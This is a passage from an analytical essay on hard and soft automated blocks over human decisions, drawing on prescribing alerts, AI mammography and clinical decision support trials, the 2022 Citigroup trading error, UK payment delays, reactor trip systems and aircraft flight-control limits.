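After the trial, the hospitals relied on pharmacists' calls again. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, some for good reason, such as patients with HIV. According to HCPLive, Strom thinks hospitals should use hard alerts very sparingly, for example when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hardly any pregnant woman needs isotretinoin, whereas some patients do need both warfarin and the antibiotic. ISMP's limit on amphotericin B resembles the isotretinoin case, so the warfarin trial is weak evidence against that limit.

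### Evidence from other blocks and alerts

Powers and colleagues found only four direct comparisons of stronger and weaker blocks in their 2018 review, and the hard stops did better in three. The review counts absolute blocks as hard stops too, so these comparisons do not show whether an absolute block is better than a hard stop with an override. According to TechTarget, a trade publication, two of the studies in the review reported that clinicians accepted the blocks well, and one attributed this to how seldom the block appeared. Powers and colleagues still ask hospitals to look carefully for possible harms and to involve users in the design, since untested blocks are more likely to have unintended effects.

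Most of the research concerns alerts in general. Bell and colleagues extracted data from 69 studies, 58 of which (84 per cent) reported better prescribing. Their discussion section gives the total as 50, apparently because it leaves out 19 studies taken from an earlier review. The better-designed studies found improvement less often. Eight of the 13 randomised trials did, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal changes.

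Effects on patients are harder to establish. Bell and colleagues mention 10 studies that measured them in their abstract but list 11 in their table. Seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay in intensive care. One found more infections after heart surgery when alerts had shortened the course of preventive antibiotics, though its researchers considered the rate acceptable. Bell and colleagues count the warfarin trial as a success for prescribing but not for patients. A note to the table describes the trial's unintended consequences as "not detrimental", but the discussion calls the delays clinically important.

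The type of check seems to matter. Checks on whether a dose was in range improved prescribing in six of seven studies, but checks for interactions between drugs did so in five of ten. This fits ISMP's preference for dose limits, since an extreme dose is wrong for almost everyone, while an interaction may be a risk worth taking. However, all six successes came from studies without random assignment, and the only randomised trial of dose checks found no effect. *Computerized dose range checking using hard and soft stop alerts* (Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman, 2017) reported fewer prescribing errors in a children's intensive care unit after the unit introduced graded dose alerts, but this was a before-and-after study, also without random assignment.

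These results do not show how strong a block should be, because Bell and colleagues class any alert that needs a response as interruptive, whether a doctor can click it away or only a pharmacist can release it. The results do show that warnings often improve prescribing, even though clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of drug-safety alerts. A hospital considering a block should therefore compare it with a well-designed warning rather than with no check.

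### Orders that expire

A block can also take effect days after the decision. In 2018 the two hospitals of a coastal health district in New South Wales, Australia, introduced software that ended antibiotic orders after five days by default. Doctors often continue antibiotics for longer than necessary, which encourages resistant bacteria. Prescribers could choose another end date or turn the function off, when ordering the drug or later.

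Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues (2022), in *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing*, compared 100 patients from 2017 with 100 from 2019. All had pneumonia caught outside hospital or an infection that had worsened chronic lung disease. The average time on antibiotics fell by about two days, and average "days of therapy", which counts each antibiotic separately, fell by about three.

It is unclear how much of this came from the five-day limit, because the hospitals had introduced electronic prescribing at the same time and Galimam and colleagues had no group with the new system but without the limit. The 2019 patients may also have been less ill in some respects, since only 10 needed intensive care, compared with 20 in 2017. Neither illness showed a significant reduction when analysed separately, possibly because the groups were small.

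The limit took effect for 34 of the 2019 patients. The medical team deliberately ended treatment for 12 of them, switched 10 from a drip to tablets and continued the antibiotic for another 10. The other two went without antibiotics unintentionally, one for 24 hours and the other for 48, with no recorded harm. Lower weekend staffing and a computer failure that sent the wards back to paper charts contributed to the missed doses.

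Despite its name, the "hardstop" is only a soft block. But a doctor who saw the warfarin message knew that the order had not gone through. With the hardstop, treatment could end while the doctor was away, and a doctor who had forgotten the limit would not have known there was anything to override. The software also goes slightly beyond a veto, because it amends the order by adding an end date that the doctor did not choose. That is a small exercise of the power to enact. Galimam and colleagues suggest having the software create a task for the team before an order expires, especially at weekends. They also worry that doctors who have to renew antibiotics repeatedly may start doing so without thinking.

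### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either sees something suspicious, a conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. In PRAIM, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied an AI system at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025). Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the system.

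The system tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for those it rated highly suspicious. If the radiologist read one of these and found nothing, the software displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and required the radiologist to accept or reject the suggestion. This is about the mildest possible soft block, since the radiologist could confirm the original reading immediately.

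Radiologists used the system for 260,739 women. They saw the safety net's alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, or 48 per cent. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Radiologists spent little extra time, typically 99 seconds on examinations with the safety net compared with 30 seconds on those the system had not classified. The second radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers anyway.

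Radiologists using the system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose whether to use the system for each examination, and they tended to use it for easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted these figures to correct for this, and a placebo comparison found little remaining bias. The clearest increase was in cancers still confined to the milk ducts, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could have been due to chance. Some cancers confined to the ducts would never have become dangerous, so the benefit is probably smaller than the number of extra diagnoses suggests.

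PRAIM's figures can also be used to estimate the effect of a real veto, which depends heavily on which decision the machine can block. Suppose radiologists had to send a case to the conference instead of dismissing an alert alone. The 1,156 rejected alerts would have added at most that many cases to the 32,341 that went to conference in the AI group, an increase of under 4 per cent. A false block would take up only some of the radiologists' time, and the benefit would be finding any cancers among the rejected alerts.

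Suppose the system could veto a recall, as an insurer in effect does by refusing to pay for further tests. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the system had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. An absolute veto would have been right in 99 per cent of these cases, a far better rate than any prescribing alert achieves, but it would also have sent home 20 women whose cancers doctors had found. Such a veto does more good than harm only if missing one cancer is less harmful than 94 unnecessary recalls.

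Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen under a bolder policy, in which no radiologist reads the examinations tagged as normal. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 17.6 per cent in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15 per cent lower. On accuracy alone, this is a good argument for giving the AI more power, but it does not settle who should explain the decision to those 20 women.

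### A second look in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with a three-year diploma. Its earlier software gave reminders about common conditions based on written decision trees. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), such rules could not handle the variety of cases a clinician sees in a day. Penda then built AI Consult, in which a language model checks the clinician's notes at key points during a visit and raises a red alert if it finds something that seems wrong or harmful. The clinician can disagree with the alert. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the tool with keeping her from missing a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

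The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Devex, a global development news organisation, reports that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent. Fewer errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. OpenAI, which makes the language model, was a partner in the study.

A 2026 follow-up by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health directly. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds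 of failure were instead 23 per cent lower with the tool, but this could easily have been chance. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The tool did improve the written record. Reviewers of 2,000 visits found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often when the clinical officer had used the tool. There was no clear difference in the prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs. The trial used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its results may understate what current models can do.

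An expert panel also examined 1,000 visits with red alerts. It rated the model's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 visits, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 visits and partly in 573, and the panel considered their response justified in 284. These results might seem to support turning Penda's red alerts into hard blocks.

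The figure of 918 does not support this by itself because an alert can be worth reading without being a good reason to stop anything, as with the Korean blood-thinner software. The clinical officers often ignored the advice, so it is also unclear from the trial whether a block would have helped patients more. They might have satisfied a block by improving their notes without changing treatment, and the trial did find better notes without a clear improvement in health.

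Overrides would also be difficult. Agweyu and colleagues note that primary care clinicians in such settings often have no senior colleague to consult. A small clinic at night might therefore have no one who could override a hard block.

### From a second look to a learned block

None of these trials tested a learned system that could impose a hard block. PRAIM and the Penda studies left the final decision to the clinician, and the warfarin trial used a fixed, one-sentence rule. The case for a learned hard block therefore has to combine evidence about learned triggers with evidence about fixed-rule blocks, and only part of the evidence about fixed-rule blocks applies to learned systems.

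The finding that blocks change behaviour more than warnings probably carries over to AI systems, since it depends on what the clinician has to do to proceed. The warfarin trial's low number of known delays carries over less well. Its designers knew exactly which orders the rule would stop, so they could list the likely exceptions in advance and write one into the message, though they still missed some. With a learned trigger, nobody can list the exceptions beforehand, and the clinician has to explain each one to whoever can override the block.

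A learned trigger can also perform differently on new patients, as the model for obstructed urinary tracts did. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. On past mammograms, the system found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, where the data differed so much that they had to reset its threshold. A badly set threshold means too many or too few prompts for a second look, but with a hard block it could hold up sound decisions at all 12 sites until someone corrected it.

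## Blocks on trades and payments in finance

British and American rules require stock-trading firms to run software with hard blocks that reject oversized orders. In 2024 British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading firm partly because it had no hard block on the total size of a trade. These blocks mostly compare an order with a fixed limit. When banks hold up a customer's payment, by contrast, it is often because a model trained on past frauds has flagged it.

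### From the trader's screen to the exchange

*Final Notice* (2024), in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains its fine on Citigroup, describes how the bank handled orders. Traders typed them into an order management system called PTE, often as a basket, meaning a group of shares to buy or sell together. PTE raised a soft block, which the trader could override alone, if the basket exceeded $100m in total, if any order in it exceeded $50m, or if an order came to more than 30 per cent of the shares traded on an average day. PTE also had hard blocks, which cancelled any single order above $2bn or 200 million shares.

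The orders that passed went to CitiSmart, a system that cuts large orders into small ones and sends them out gradually. CitiSmart could suspend an order partway through, for example if the share price had moved too far since the order arrived. The trader could not lift a suspension, but the staff who monitored CitiSmart could.

Article 15 of the UK's algorithmic trading rules, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, allows a firm to submit an order that its own limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

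The exchange then runs its own checks. The FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires the exchange to reject orders that exceed its limits on price, value or volume, though it can authorise a larger order if the firm asks. The London Stock Exchange's owner, LSEG (2021), also describes a daily cap on the sum of a user's open orders and completed trades, which could catch a large position built up from small orders.

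If a bad order gets through all of this, the firm can still withdraw any part that has not yet traded. The UK rules on *Means to ensure resilience* require every firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately.

### The $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a $58m basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. A tool that traders used to build such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly in PTE. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the trader had created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444bn.

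The trader checked the size of the trade in a field that should have multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so PTE used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56, PTE raised 711 alerts in a window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without scrolling through the list. The soft block for the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure, because PTE lacked the market data to calculate one.

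The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248bn. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA describes what happened to the basket as follows (values rounded).

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PTE's hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7bn |
| CitiSmart began to sell, then suspended them | 242 | $163bn |
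| Nothing suspended them | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Total entered | 349 | $444bn |

The FCA says in its summary of the case that Citigroup's controls blocked $255bn, the sum of the first two rows. But CitiSmart rejected the seven orders in the second row because data were missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, not because the orders were too large.

CitiSmart also sent its monitoring staff 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass the alerts on. As share prices fell, that desk rang other traders and searched the news for an explanation. A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. This team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

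The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07, when a screen showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet in their favour. After several attempts, the basket was cancelled at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after the trader had entered it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4bn of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4 per cent, and the firm lost $48m.

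### What the case supports

Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the firm had never extended it to London. In 2022 the limit was $4bn. The mistaken basket was 111 times that limit and the intended one about a seventieth of it, so even a crude limit would have blocked the mistake without blocking the intended trade. ISMP wants the same kind of narrow trigger for catastrophic doses. The firm can split or authorise the occasional genuine basket above $4bn. Citigroup added the block in London 11 days after the incident.

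The existing hard blocks failed because they applied to each stock separately. With 349 stocks in the basket, the average order was worth about $1.3bn, below the $2bn limit. Citigroup has since cut that limit to $250m.

The case also gives some support to ISMP's worry that people override soft blocks without thinking. The cluttered window may explain the first override, but the second window showed a single total more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, and the trader accepted that too. One incident cannot show how often this happens. Regulators investigate the errors that get through, so their notices don't include traders who read a soft block and correct the order.

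The slow pace of the sales helped more than any of the warnings. CitiSmart was spreading them over the whole day, so after 14 minutes it had completed less than 1 per cent of the $189bn it received. If it had sent everything to the exchanges at once, the trader would have noticed too late to stop the sales.

None of this supports giving a learned model the power to block trades it classifies as unwise. The trader would have agreed that the $444bn basket was a mistake, and a computer could detect it from its size alone. Whether it was wise to sell $58m of European shares that morning is a matter of judgement, and the buyers may well have disagreed with the seller. A model would have to make that judgement better than the trader, and the success of a size limit is not evidence that any model can. The missing price feed disabled the only alert on the basket's total value, and a model that relies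 on dozens of feeds has more ways to fail like this.

Even a simple size limit can do harm, as Citigroup found in May 2018. A client wanted to move shares from another bank, so Citigroup had to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the same closing price. The two orders would have cancelled each other out, but each exceeded the exchange's €20m limit, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction without a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7m. In its own review, Citigroup blamed software that neither split large orders nor showed that the two belonged together. But the exchange's limit also contributed to the loss, because it blocked two orders that would have been harmless together and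 staff then tried to get round it.

### The rules behind the fines

The FCA fined Citigroup's firm £27.8m and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9m, each after a 30 per cent discount for settling. Both regulators said the missing limit on total value was the primary control against this type of error. They also criticised the alert window and the monitoring. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been warning the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

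Article 15 requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It gives no figures and does not mention baskets. Citigroup had one such veto, a limit on the value of each order, so its offence was mainly a failure to put effective limits where they were needed. The FCA also objected to the control that suspended an order when the share price moved too far. Citigroup had raised that control's threshold from 5 to 15 per cent during the turmoil of March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident, when it returned the threshold to 5 per cent.

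The Prudential Regulation Authority found other ways Citigroup's blocks had weakened without anyone deciding to remove them. In about a year, traders in one business changed a limit on order value 985 times without the approval the firm's policy required. In 2021 a software defect switched off another control, and nobody noticed for four months. Citigroup's system then sent an exchange more than a million orders in half an hour, and the firm learned of the problem from the exchange.

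The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires their systems to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so a customer cannot relax them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply, which makes a named person accountable for the block.

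Under the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), sending an order to the exchange and cancelling it at once does not count as blocking it, because the order might trade in the meantime. A broker may raise a credit or capital limit after it has blocked an order, but must record the reasons. The staff also expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a particular limit, which is easy enough when the limit is based on a customer's finances and usual trading. A broker whose limits came from a model would have to explain what the model had learned, and do so again after each retraining.

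Firms do not always manage their fixed limits well either. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined a sample of firms that trade with their own money. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it found unclear ownership of trade controls and inconsistent testing records, among other weaknesses.

### Halts that end by themselves

A market-wide trading halt is a much blunter veto, because it stops everyone's trades, sound or not. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close before 3.25 p.m., share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent before that time stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. No trader or broker can override a halt, but it expires without anyone's approval, whereas CitiSmart's suspensions stayed in place until a member of staff lifted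 them.

The fixed length of a trading halt makes an absolute block easier to justify. Nobody can tell within minutes whether a sudden fall in prices reflects bad news or a typing error, and a short halt gives people time to find out. If the halt was unnecessary, it has delayed most traders by only 15 minutes, but it does more harm to a fund that must sell immediately to repay a loan.

A trading halt with a known trigger can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016 China introduced trading halts triggered by falls of 5 and 7 per cent. They closed its stock markets early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme.

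Trading halts cannot replace limits on individual orders, because prices must fall before a halt begins. The drop of just over 4 per cent during the Citigroup incident would not have triggered the American halt. The SEC's staff describe pauses in trading single stocks as a way to limit the effects of errors, and consider it critically important to stop errors before they reach the market. British rules leave more of the design of halts to each exchange, which must set its own policy for managing volatility under the FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*.

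### Held payments

The Citigroup trader would have welcomed a block, but a customer whom a fraudster has talked into sending money wants the payment to go through and may insist on it when the bank calls. Bankers call this authorised push payment fraud. A soft block does little against it, because the deceived customer can override the block.

A firm can set limits for its own traders, but a bank that blocks a payment overrules a customer's decision about their own money. British law has generally expected banks to follow customers' payment instructions. Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, describe a case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold a bank liable for making a payment that its customer had been tricked into authorising. The court reasoned that the duty in question only required the bank to act within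 its customer's authority.

Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have allowed banks and other payment firms to delay some sterling payments within the UK. By the end of the business day after it receives the order, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may then delay the payment for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, but not beyond the fourth business day after receiving the order. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) describes this as an extra 72 hours, though a weekend makes it longer. A payment ordered on a Thursday could wait until the following Wednesday.

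The delay is a hard block because the customer cannot release the payment. Unlike a trading halt, it can permanently stop the customer's decision from taking effect, because the bank may decide not to pay.

### How many held payments are genuine

The regulations do not require banks to publish how many of the payments they delay turn out to be genuine, so they provide no false-block rate to compare with those for prescribing alerts. The rate could be high because fraud is rare among ordinary payments. Suppose that 100 payments in a million are fraudulent, and that a model flags 60 of them along with 0.1 per cent of the genuine ones. The bank would then hold about 1,000 genuine payments and 60 fraudulent ones, so only about 6 per cent of its blocks would be correct. Holding them all does more good than harm if preventing one fraud outweighs the harm of about 17 needless delays. That is easy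 to believe if the fraud would have taken someone's savings and the delay lasts an afternoon, but less so if the delay makes a family lose a house.

Banks can learn from their blocks more easily than hospitals can. A hospital seldom discovers what a blocked drug would have done, but a bank can investigate a payment while it is on hold and record whether it was genuine. Some of these records will be wrong because some deceived customers will say that a fraudulent payment is genuine. If the bank trains its next model on their answers, the model will learn to let similar payments through.

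The bank's incentives may also lead it to block too many payments. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of this fraud, up to £85,000 each. Under the regulations, a bank that delays a payment is liable for any resulting charges and interest, even if it never makes the payment, but the regulations do not mention larger losses such as a lost house or a ruined business deal. The bank therefore bears much of the cost of a missed fraud but perhaps little of the cost of a false block. However, an FCA consultation paper points out that the law permits delays without requiring them, and that the policy aims to minimise the effect on legitimate payments.

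### Reasons and redress

By the end of the next business day, a bank that delays a payment must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and what information the bank needs to decide. This goes further than most of the medical systems, and it limits how banks can use a learned model to trigger delays. According to *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*, from the legal news service FIN, the FCA's guidance requires an objective factual foundation for the suspicion. A risk score of 0.8 alone would seem a poor reason to give a customer. If the model flagged the payment because the receiving account is two days old and other customers have complained about it, the bank can state those facts, and the customer can dispute them.

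A customer harmed by a false block can complain. The law firm TLT notes that payment firms must take appropriate action to put right harm to customers and tell them how to use alternative dispute resolution, which settles complaints outside court. These remedies may compensate a customer for a lost purchase but usually come too late to save it.

### Frozen accounts

The 2024 regulations let a bank delay a single payment. Freezing an account is much more drastic because it also stops payments for rent and groceries. The estimated 17 needless delays for each fraud prevented may be acceptable when each delay affects one payment, but cutting 17 households off from their wages would be much more harmful. A model may therefore be accurate enough to justify holding payments but not freezing accounts.

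Freezes can also last longer. Under Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and after a refusal the bank may have to wait another 31 days, or longer if a court extends the period. It can be a crime for the bank to tell the customer that it has reported the suspicion, so the 2024 regulations waive the duty to give reasons where giving them would be unlawful. The customer may then lose access to the money without being told why, and so not know which fact to dispute.

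## When stopping is itself dangerous: aircraft, reactors and trains

A block protects people only if the process has a safe state, meaning a condition in which operators can leave it without serious harm. A bank can keep an account frozen for weeks, and although the customer may suffer, the money stays where it is. Pilots cannot stop an airliner in mid-air in the same way.

In the formula for the value of a block, this condition affects *H*, the harm that a correct block averts. *H* is the harm the bad decision would have done minus the harm done by stopping. If the decision would have done 10 units of harm and stopping does 1, a correct block averts 9. If stopping does 12, a correct block adds 2 units of harm, and a system that blocks more bad decisions does more harm overall.

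### Safe states on rails, in reactors and in flight

Of the three, trains are the easiest to stop safely. If a driver passes a red signal, automatic train protection applies the brakes, and the train can then stand on the track for hours. Most faults also stop the train. In the usual air brake, pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so a burst pipe stops the train and delays the passengers.

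A stationary train can be dangerous if it is in the wrong place. In Daegu, South Korea, in February 2003, an arsonist set fire to an underground train, and a second train pulled in beside it. A fire detector cut the power, so the second train could not leave, and many of the 192 people who died were on it. On many modern trains, when a passenger pulls the emergency handle, the driver can delay braking so that the train stops at a station instead of in a tunnel.

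A reactor is harder to stop because, although control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. This heat is about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and about half a per cent a day later. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that means about 200 megawatts just after shutdown and 15 megawatts the next day. Shutdown is safe only while something carries this heat away. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

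An aircraft can stop safely before take-off, but once in the air it has to keep moving fast enough, and at a suitable angle, for its wings to hold it up. A system that rejects a pilot's command therefore has to leave the aircraft doing something else that is safe. Inagaki's driver faced the same problem when locked in a lane behind a braking tanker.

### Voting among sensors

A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down when there is danger and leave it alone when there is none, even if some sensors are faulty. According to the NRC's *Reactor Trip System*, a review plan from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the system includes everything from the sensors to the devices that act on their signals. A common design works as follows:

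1. Four separate channels, each with its own sensor, measure the same quantity, such as the pressure in the reactor.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a fixed limit and votes to shut down if the reading is past it.
3. If at least two of the four channels vote to shut down, the logic signals the trip breakers to open.
4. The open breakers cut the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, and the rods fall into the core.

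The rods need no power to fall, so a power cut also shuts the reactor down.

To see why engineers chose two out of four, suppose that each channel misses a real danger with probability *p* and raises a false alarm with probability *q*, and that the channels fail independently. The system misses the danger only if at least three channels do, which has the probability 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴. It shuts down needlessly if at least two channels raise a false alarm, which has the probability 6*q*²(1 − *q*)² + 4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴. With an invented figure of 1 per cent for both *p* and *q*, the possible arrangements compare like this:

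| Votes needed to shut down | Misses a real danger | Shuts down needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

With two channels, as with Sah and Stiglitz's two judges, designers can make missed shutdowns rarer only by making needless ones more common, or the reverse. Requiring two votes out of four channels reduces both errors. It also lets technicians work on one channel while the reactor runs. If they set that channel to vote for shutdown, one vote from the other three is enough to shut the reactor down, but the chance of a needless shutdown is then about 3 per cent.

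These figures assume that the channels fail independently. If a tenth of each channel's misses came from a cause that disabled all four at once, the system would miss about 0.1 per cent of dangers, roughly 250 times the share in the table. The NRC's *Issue 75* describes a shared failure of this kind at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the reactor failed to shut down automatically because neither of its two trip breakers opened. Improper maintenance had worn out the relays that should have released them. Both times, the operators shut the reactor down by hand.

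Voting among learned triggers would have the same problem. Li and Hai found that repeated runs of one language model made nearly the same mistakes, so four copies of a model would be little better than a single channel.

### Running to completion

US regulations require nuclear plants licensed under the current rules to comply with the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for reactor safety systems, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide. Once a protective action has begun, automatically or by hand, the standard requires it to run to completion, and only a deliberate act by an operator can return the system to normal. An older standard, quoted in another NRC document, includes "initiation and completion" in its definition of a protective function.

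IEEE 603 requires a reactor's protective action to run to completion once it starts, because stopping halfway could leave the plant neither running normally nor safely shut down. If a pressure reading dips back below its limit while the control rods are falling, the rods must still go all the way in. This makes an automatic shutdown almost impossible to override during the seconds it takes. But the standard does not forbid deliberate intervention by operators, and cooling goes on for days and needs adjusting.

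### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, stopped working. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out to show that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

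About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. They had been trained not to let it fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Less than three minutes after the pumps started, the operators switched one off and cut back the flow from the other. The reactor was actually losing water, and the level in the pressuriser was misleading because steam was forming elsewhere. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

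The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is strong evidence for letting a protective action finish. The automatic system responded to falling pressure, which correctly indicated a leak, while the trained operators were misled by a rising water level.

The accident is weaker evidence for denying operators all control over the pumps. Overfilling the pressuriser is a real danger in other situations, and people eventually found the leak and restored the cooling. The operators relied on one gauge, but a rule might have required them to keep the pumps running until several independent measurements showed that the core was covered.

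### Limits on the pilot's controls

On an Airbus airliner such as the A330, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In the standard operating mode, called "normal law", the computers keep the aircraft within certain limits however far the pilot moves the stick. For example, they will not let the A330 bank beyond 67 degrees. The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall, which means they lose much of their lift.

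Boeing has traditionally designed controls that resist a pilot who exceeds a limit but that the pilot can overpower. On the 777, for example, the control wheel pushes back if the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees. In the terms used for hospital orders, this is a soft block, whereas the Airbus limit is an absolute block, because the crew can get past it only by switching off enough equipment to make the computers revert to a different mode.

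With the Airbus design, a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick fully back and get as much lift as the wings can produce, without having to judge where the stall begins. Defenders of the Boeing approach often cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5*g*, five times the force of gravity and roughly twice the usual design limit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. A hard limit at 2.5*g* might have prevented that recovery, though stricter limits earlier in the flight might have prevented the dive.

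An absolute block of this kind also depends on accurate sensor data. When the computers detect certain faults, the A330 reverts to a control mode called "alternate law", which lacks the main stall protection. This happened on Air France flight 447 in June 2009, after ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The crew held the nose too high, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Removing a limit that may rest on false data is sensible, but the pilots then lose its protection while their instruments are also unreliable.

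### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, false data set off the protection on another A330 as it cruised at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), reconstructs how the computers processed the data.

The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. The computers used the average of the left sensor and one of the right sensors, instead of the middle of all three readings, which is the usual way to ignore a faulty sensor. The two sensors on the right could both be wrong in the same way, for example when the aircraft slipped sideways, and the middle reading would then be wrong too. The computers also checked the two sensors they averaged against the middle reading. If either differed too much, the computers used the last good value for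 1.2 seconds. If a sensor's data stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that sensor for the rest of the flight.

At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted one fresh average without this check. A second short spike arriving 1.2 seconds after the first could therefore get through, and one of the three units that processed the sensor data began to produce such spikes. The computers averaged the true angle of 2.3 degrees with a false one of 50.6 and got about 26 degrees, well above the angle at which the aircraft would stall. They then moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. The stall protection accounted for 4 of those degrees, and a separate correction for a nose-up tendency at high speed accounted for the other 6.

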